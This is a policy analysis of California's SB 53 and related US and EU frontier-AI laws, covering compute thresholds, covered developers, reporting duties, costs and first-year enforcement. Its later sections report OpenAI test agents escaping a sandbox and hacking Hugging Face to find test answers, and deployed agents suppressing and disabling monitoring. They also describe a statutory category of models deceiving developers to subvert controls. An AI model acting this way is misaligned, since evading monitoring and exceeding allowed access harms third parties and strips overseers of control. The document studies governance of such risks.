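By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing power came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One of these, the B200, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Large developers negotiate private contracts, so the price they pay has to be estimated. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents over the year, where one H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches an H100's peak speed. That comes to 8.8 billion H100-equivalent hours at about $1.80 each, so $2 an hour is a fair round number for 2025. Epoch AI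 reports that rental prices then rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests $2.60.

| | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million | 694 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 29 days | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $14 million | $139 million | $1.4 billion |
| B200s needed to finish in 29 days | 4,400 | 44,000 | 440,000 |
| Cost at 2026 prices ($2.60 per H100-equivalent hour) | $18 million | $181 million | $1.8 billion |

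On these figures, a developer in 2026 needed fewer than half as many chips but paid more for the run. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the cost, to about $90 million for 10^26 operations, without changing the number of operations counted under the law.

Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, it would be almost nine years before a training run of 10^26 operations cost as little as a run of 10^25 does today, so cheaper chips alone won't bring many new firms over the threshold soon.

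### What the rental bill leaves out

The largest omission is the experiments developers run on smaller models to test many training methods before committing to a big run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it makes the large bet. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving customers. Half of $16 billion is $8 billion, or 57 times the cost of one run at the American threshold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

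Staff are also expensive. A hypothetical but plausible team of 300 researchers and engineers at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, more than twice as much as the training run.

A developer that rents chips for only 29 days pays $139 million, but cloud companies usually want longer commitments for 100,000 linked chips. Renting them for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $1.75 billion. Building a data centre costs even more. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. At that rate of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, enough hardware to do a 10^26 run in a month would cost $5 billion.

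A single run of 10^26 operations now costs the leading developers a small share of their compute budgets. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and such a run would have taken almost a third of that amount. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the same run at 2026 prices would have taken less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

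### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power, owned or rented, five developers were using in December 2025. The last column of the table shows how long each fleet would take to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. No developer would devote its whole fleet to one run, so the times only give a sense of scale.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% range | Time for 10^26 operations on the whole fleet |
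|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.7 days |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the two companies divide their chips among frontier models, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the five as the developers that probably have the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't yet cover Chinese firms.

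The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 38% of the about 16 million operating worldwide, assuming that chips take three months to install after sale. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use.

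The world has enough chips for many more firms to cross the 10^26 threshold. A fleet of 100,000 H100s is only 0.6% of the total in operation. But much of the remaining hardware is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or run existing models, and its users have no reason to spend billions building a frontier laboratory.

### Which models have crossed

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately. Sorting its list by developer gives:

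| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 | Largest estimate on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | US | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | US | 2 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | US | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) |
| Inflection | US | 2 | Inflection-2 and 2.5, 1.0 × 10^25 |
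| Nvidia | US | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 |

American developers trained 26 of the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of those. Of the 33, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 operations. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI thinks it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it may be below the threshold. Grok 4, which xAI released after Grok-3, is also above the threshold. At about 5 × 10^26 operations, it is still the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

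The true number is almost certainly higher. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. It has also had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so there is no comparable count for the models of 2026. For eight of the 33 models on the list, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, there is no compute figure, only a judgement that training must have exceeded 10^25. Several other figures were estimated from test scores, a method whose results differed from known values by an average factor of 2.2.

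### The firms California covers

SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for firms that pass both the compute test and the $500 million revenue test. The state doesn't publish a list of covered firms, but each must publish a framework, and two firms have explicitly linked theirs to the law. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act and applies it to frontier models as the act defines them. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Neither company would need to publish a framework under the law unless it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and both easily pass the revenue test.

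xAI has the best-documented model. If the estimate for Grok-3 were three times too high, which is the margin that Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives for its "confident" figures, the model would still have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The company is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the total.

The evidence that Google and Meta have crossed the threshold is indirect but strong. Each had around a million H100-equivalents or more for frontier work at the end of 2025. A training run large enough to cross the threshold would take that much hardware three days, and neither firm could easily have stayed competitive for long without one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are much the same risks the law covers.

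Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are possible additions. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) a month after SB 53 took effect, but this doesn't prove that the law covers the company, because firms had written such documents voluntarily for years. METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Cohere, Naver, G42 and the start-up Magic, none of which appears on the list of models above even 10^25. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier projects.

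That makes five firms that are very probably covered and three that may be. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the same range, "approximately five to eight companies", but also states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The two statements can't both be right, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. If no model had passed 10^26, the law would cover only a firm in the middle of its first such run.

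The statement about models is wrong. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law. Even GPT-4, from 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold compute, so the leading models were never several orders of magnitude below it. Brookings seems to have treated the revenue test as an alternative way for a firm to be covered instead of an additional requirement, which would explain how it counted covered firms without any covered models. Its examples include Microsoft but not xAI.

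The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that the thresholds capture only three models, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI". That fits the public estimates better, although the piece also describes a power for the attorney general to redefine large developers, which the legislature removed before passing the bill. Three known models are compatible with five to eight covered firms because other firms may have undisclosed models above the thresholds.

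### Developers below the threshold

According to 2025 estimates, every Chinese and European model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus used about a third of that amount and Mistral Large 2 about a fifth. Both exceed the EU's threshold, so they are presumed risky under European law but are not covered by the American laws.

Chinese developers have fewer chips, but probably enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 reached SpaceX's target of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has roughly 100,000, which could complete such a run in about a month at normal utilisation. A Chinese firm that did this would also face the revenue test. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much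 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the test counts all revenue, so ByteDance and Huawei would pass because of their other business, while a specialist such as Zhipu might not.

The American tests apply whether or not a developer releases a model's weights, but developers of open-weight models have mostly stayed below 10^26 too. Among the 33 models, the largest finished one with downloadable weights was Llama 3.1 405B, at 38% of the threshold. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measured open models' lag behind the best closed models at only about four months.

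No developer is known to escape the heavier duties through the revenue test alone. The three developers on the list most likely to have had less than $500 million in revenue are Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, and all three were also below the compute threshold. For now, the revenue test matters mainly to future start-ups like the hypothetical Birch. Such start-ups would still have the lighter duties, including whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

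### Forecasts of the number of models

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers' budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) tries to estimate how many more.

The projection starts from all the computation the world uses for AI and assumes that it will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a historical growth rate of 6.3 and a published forecast of 3.4, with three times as much weight on the forecast. The projection assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

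The number of developers that can match the largest training run depends heavily on that run's share of all training compute. If the share is half, at most two developers can do a run that size, and if it is 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between those values and ran the model 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
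|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the ranges contained every observed count. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. They also warn that the counts don't equal the number of regulated models because, for example, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or America.

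Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then applies the historical spread of smaller models below it. The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, gives 10 and 61, and an aggressive one gives 80 and 528. The two forecasts agree closely for the end of 2026, but this is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

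The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has roughly followed Kumar and Manning's forecast. The count of 33 in mid-2025 was on course for about 45 by the end of the year. The number of publicly known models above 10^26 is well behind. The three known models are at the very bottom of their range for the end of 2025, and nobody has documented close to the 24 they expected by the end of 2026. They also expected about two models above 10^27 by then, but the largest known run used half that much compute.

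Secrecy probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI had over four times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and it would be strange if none of the increase had gone into larger models. Developers may also have done fewer giant runs than the forecasters assumed, because they found better uses for the compute. Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer, and some observers blame its lack of the algorithmic improvements other laboratories had found through experiments. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each explanation contributes unless the developers disclose it.

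Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest training run so far. A threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 across those years. The number stays steady because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. The largest known run is 5 × 10^26, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, between the European and American figures.

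### More models from the same firms

Neither forecast covers the number of firms, which has grown more slowly than the number of models. At the end of 2023, three developers (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had trained four models above 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained 33 such models, about an eightfold increase in models and a fourfold increase in developers.

A developer publishes one framework however many models it trains, but must publish a transparency report for each new model. If the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 were spread across developers as widely as the 33 on the 2025 list, they would come from about 29 developers. If every developer trained as many models as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which averaged more than six each, there would be only 13 developers. That is still more than California covers today, but most of the extra reports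 would come from firms that already file them.

Chip supply makes the lower number more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leaders that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than everyone else would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This may not happen if investors lose patience or rivals buy more chips. Firms can also leave the frontier. Inflection was one of the first three developers above 10^25, but it stopped competing there after Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in 2024.

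The spread of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a rough idea of how quickly developers might pass 10^26. OpenAI released the first such model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and a little over two years later 12 developers had trained one. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. At the same pace, about a dozen developers would have passed 10^26 by the middle of 2027, but the real number will probably be lower because each training run would cost about ten times as much.

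## What covered developers must report, and how heavy the duties are

California's SB 53 is the best guide to what a covered developer must do, because the New York and Illinois laws follow it closely. Alder, the invented laboratory with $12 billion in annual revenue, is an example of a large frontier developer. Suppose it begins training a new model in February 2027, starts using it internally in April, and releases it on 1 June.

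### From the framework to the release

Before any of this, Alder must have a frontier AI framework on its website. The enacted text of *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lists ten subjects the framework must address. Alder must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around the controls on it.

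Alder must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a safety requirement on 20 May, release the model under the relaxed version on 1 June, and wait until 19 June to publish the change.

Alder must report separately on the internal use that starts in April. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a list of late amendments in a California Legislature analysis.

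By 1 June, Alder must publish a transparency report on the new model. For any frontier developer, large or small, the report has to give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it.

Most firms would put all of this in an ordinary product announcement. Only large developers must add safety information: summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A developer can put everything in a system card or model card, the technical document that many laboratories already publish with a new model.

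The duty applies when a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count. If Alder never released the model and only used it to speed up its own research, it would not have to publish a transparency report, however capable the model was. The confidential summaries would then be the state's main source of information.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

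After release, and also before it, Alder must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

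The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. For example, SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state, even for the world's most capable model, unless someone was hurt as a result.

A developer ordinarily has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If Alder discovers one on 10 July, it has until 25 July. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be brief, but it must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Alder can amend the report later but doesn't have to.

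SB 53 also protects some of the employees who might notice a problem first. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent these warnings. If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

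The whistleblower protection is strong but covers few people. A covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes many of the engineers who train the models. Those engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, give the employee who raised the concern monthly updates, and share the warnings with officers and directors every quarter. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer and only the internal channel is limited to large ones, although the law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the duties of large developers.

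| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | At or before release | The public |
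| Risk assessments and results in that report | Large frontier developers | At or before release | The public, in summary and with redactions |
| Critical safety incident reports | Every frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |
| No retaliation against covered employees | Every frontier developer | Continuous | Not applicable |
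| Anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to the employee | The firm's officers and directors |

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For large frontier developers, this ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

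SB 53 places some duties on all frontier developers, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. If Birch, the invented start-up with almost no revenue, released its model without a transparency report, it would break the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The attorney general would have to use another statute.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

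Alder doesn't need anyone's approval to train or release its model. SB 53 doesn't specify which tests Alder must run or set a level of risk above which it must stop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted shortly before the bill passed that it prescribed no particular standards.

Covered developers must describe how they define and assess a threshold, but very different frameworks would meet that requirement. One developer might promise to withhold any model that gives a biology graduate significant help with a weapon, and pay outside specialists to run the trials. Another might promise only to "consider additional safeguards" if its own staff judge that a model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

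Some of the ten subjects are also less demanding than they sound. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer could probably comply by writing that it uses them occasionally, when management thinks it useful. The July 2025 version of California's bill went further and would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to develop, and the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote.

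### What the public sees of the tests

A large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but not the test questions, the number of attempts or how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability. It can also redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of these redactions are sensible, since a full account of how a model helped design a weapon would itself be dangerous. The developer must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to send that version to the state.

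A report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 gives some idea of how much choice a developer has over what to include, though it was an account of tests that had gone wrong rather than a transparency report on a new model. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The August report acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking skills, and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It also described new safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

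California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 similar incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders couldn't judge that for themselves. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report an incident only if it fell into one of the four categories.

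### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. If Alder discovered an incident on 10 July, it would have to report it to New York by 13 July and to California by 25 July. New York can also fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, so the duties may grow without a new statute.

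Illinois changes more, because it will require large developers to get outside audits from 1 January 2028, two years before the audit requirement California abandoned would have taken effect. A developer operating in all three states will probably commission one audit and use the results everywhere, so the Illinois requirement could provide much of the checking that California left out.

How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. Comparing a developer's records with its framework could reveal a skipped test or a disabled safeguard, but not that the framework was too lenient. The FRONTIER Act bill would have separate licensed organisations assess whether the framework is strict enough, though only for the very largest developers.

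The EU's AI Act relies less on a provider's own promises. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by attacking it, using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from hackers, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Like providers of less capable general-purpose models, it must produce technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

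A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details, and a provider that signs it can use it to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and agree not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The level is still largely the provider's choice, but a regulator can dispute it. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

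- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July attack on Hugging Face was reportable under European law, but warns that future incidents may not be. One weak point is that the act mostly regulates models that a provider has put on the European market, and an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco may never have been on any market.

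Europe is also much stricter about enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test the model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Of these powers, SB 53 gives California's attorney general only the power to seek a fine.

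### What compliance costs

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The nearest official figure is for the abandoned federal rule of 2024, which the Commerce Department expected to require 5,000 hours of paperwork a year across all companies. SB 53 probably takes more time, since it requires a framework and public reports as well as answers to a survey.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that Alder employs 20 people full-time on the documents, the incident system and the legal review, at $500,000 each per year. The team would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.08% of Alder's revenue and 7% of the $139 million rental bill for one training run at the threshold. For a firm with revenue just above $500 million, the same team would cost 2% of revenue, which is noticeable but manageable for a company that trains frontier models. Birch, in the lower tier, would need a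 page or two of product information, a procedure for incidents, and notices telling covered employees of their rights.

The added burden is smaller still, because the largest developers already did much of the work. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state and international rules up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the stricter state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirrored what industry was already doing.

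For such a firm, SB 53 adds the confidential summaries, the incident deadlines, the anonymous channel and the legal risk of breaking its own promises. It also makes it harder to stop publishing risk assessments. Before 2026, a laboratory under commercial pressure could quietly stop and face nothing worse than bad press. To limit duplication, the law allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers use a federal incident reporting system instead, if the federal government creates one that is equivalent or stricter.

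The fines are small for the firms that face them. OpenAI reportedly had about $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so ten maximum penalties of $1 million each would have cost it less than seven hours of revenue. Even for a developer with $500 million of annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. A 3% European fine on OpenAI's revenue would be $390 million.

Late amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Even $10 million would have been less than seven hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so the cut weakens deterrence less than its size suggests. A developer's stronger reasons to comply are probably its reputation, its investors and the chance that a missing document will be used against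 it in a larger lawsuit.

### The first year

The July hack was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it. According to Bonta's later complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face found that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They had accessed five customer datasets.

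Under SB 53's wording, such an event can go unreported. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, so only the deception category could have applied. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But breaking out of an environment isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could have argued that the episode didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

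OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it then asked the state for a stronger law, as Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A firm in that position stands to gain from a wider reporting duty, because the duty would also bind its competitors, and a firm that knows exactly what it must report has less to fear from a prosecutor who uses vaguer laws.

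The clearest allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. The group argued that this may have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment was part of OpenAI's framework, the law would cover the alleged failure, because a large developer must follow its framework and summarise its assessments when it releases a model.

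Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

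In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to a critical safety incident than the hack does, because it involved subverting the developer's monitoring and the agents were in use rather than being tested. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the agents used deception and how much the episode raised catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report, the public can't obtain it, because incident reports are also exempt from disclosure.

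Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, both far older than SB 53. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

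The general law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication separately, so the general law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Under the general law, a judge could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

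No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, but this is weak evidence about compliance, since developers could be obeying the law or the state could be failing to catch violations. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incidents, with the first due by January 2027. It must anonymise and combine the information, and with so few firms covered, it may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

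The two main studies of the law's first year are more useful on its design than on compliance. The American Enterprise Institute credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. The Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues says some basic decisions had yet to be made in November 2026, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incidents they hear about. It also calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, a recommendation the Hugging Face case supports. Its writers know the subject well, and some are no longer outsiders. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

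### Whether the duties are too weak to verify anything

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in late 2025 that SB 53 was too weak to become the national standard. The group accepts that the law makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments, but objects that nobody systematically checks whether they keep them. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

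Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing SB 53 with general principles of AI governance. It concludes that dealing with catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of these principles because it had compulsory audits, a regulatory board and limits on releasing dangerous models.

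Brookings offers the best reply, which is that developers have to report repeatedly. Yearly framework reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports let state officials compare what a developer told them in March with what it told them in June. A developer that distorts the facts would have to do so consistently across these reports, and each materially false statement would be a separate risk.

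The events of 2026 support the critics more than the reply to them. Bonta's office learned of the 80 incidents through an investigation that began only after OpenAI itself announced a hack. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not frameworks or internal-use summaries. It also doesn't give the office the power to demand the tests behind them, which limits how useful the summaries are to officials.

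The law does make some things checkable, so the objection goes too far if it means that nothing is. The Midas Project based its complaint on a comparison of what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, which required no inside access. Outsiders can therefore catch a missing document fairly easily, but it would take an auditor or an official with access to tell whether a published result is accurate.

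### Whether the duties breed defensive paperwork

The opposite objection is that legal duties make safety documents worse. Before 2026, a laboratory could publish an ambitious safety plan and fall short of it at little legal risk. Under SB 53, failing to follow the plan is a violation. A cautious lawyer would replace "we will test every model for loss of control before release" with "we assess relevant risks as appropriate", and safety researchers would spend time on wording instead of tests. On this view, the law could leave the public with longer documents and less information, much as companies often list every conceivable danger in the risk sections of their filings without saying which ones matter.

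The dispute over OpenAI's risk assessments shows that developers have an incentive to keep their commitments vague. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because the company had made a definite commitment, and a vaguer one would have been safer for the company.

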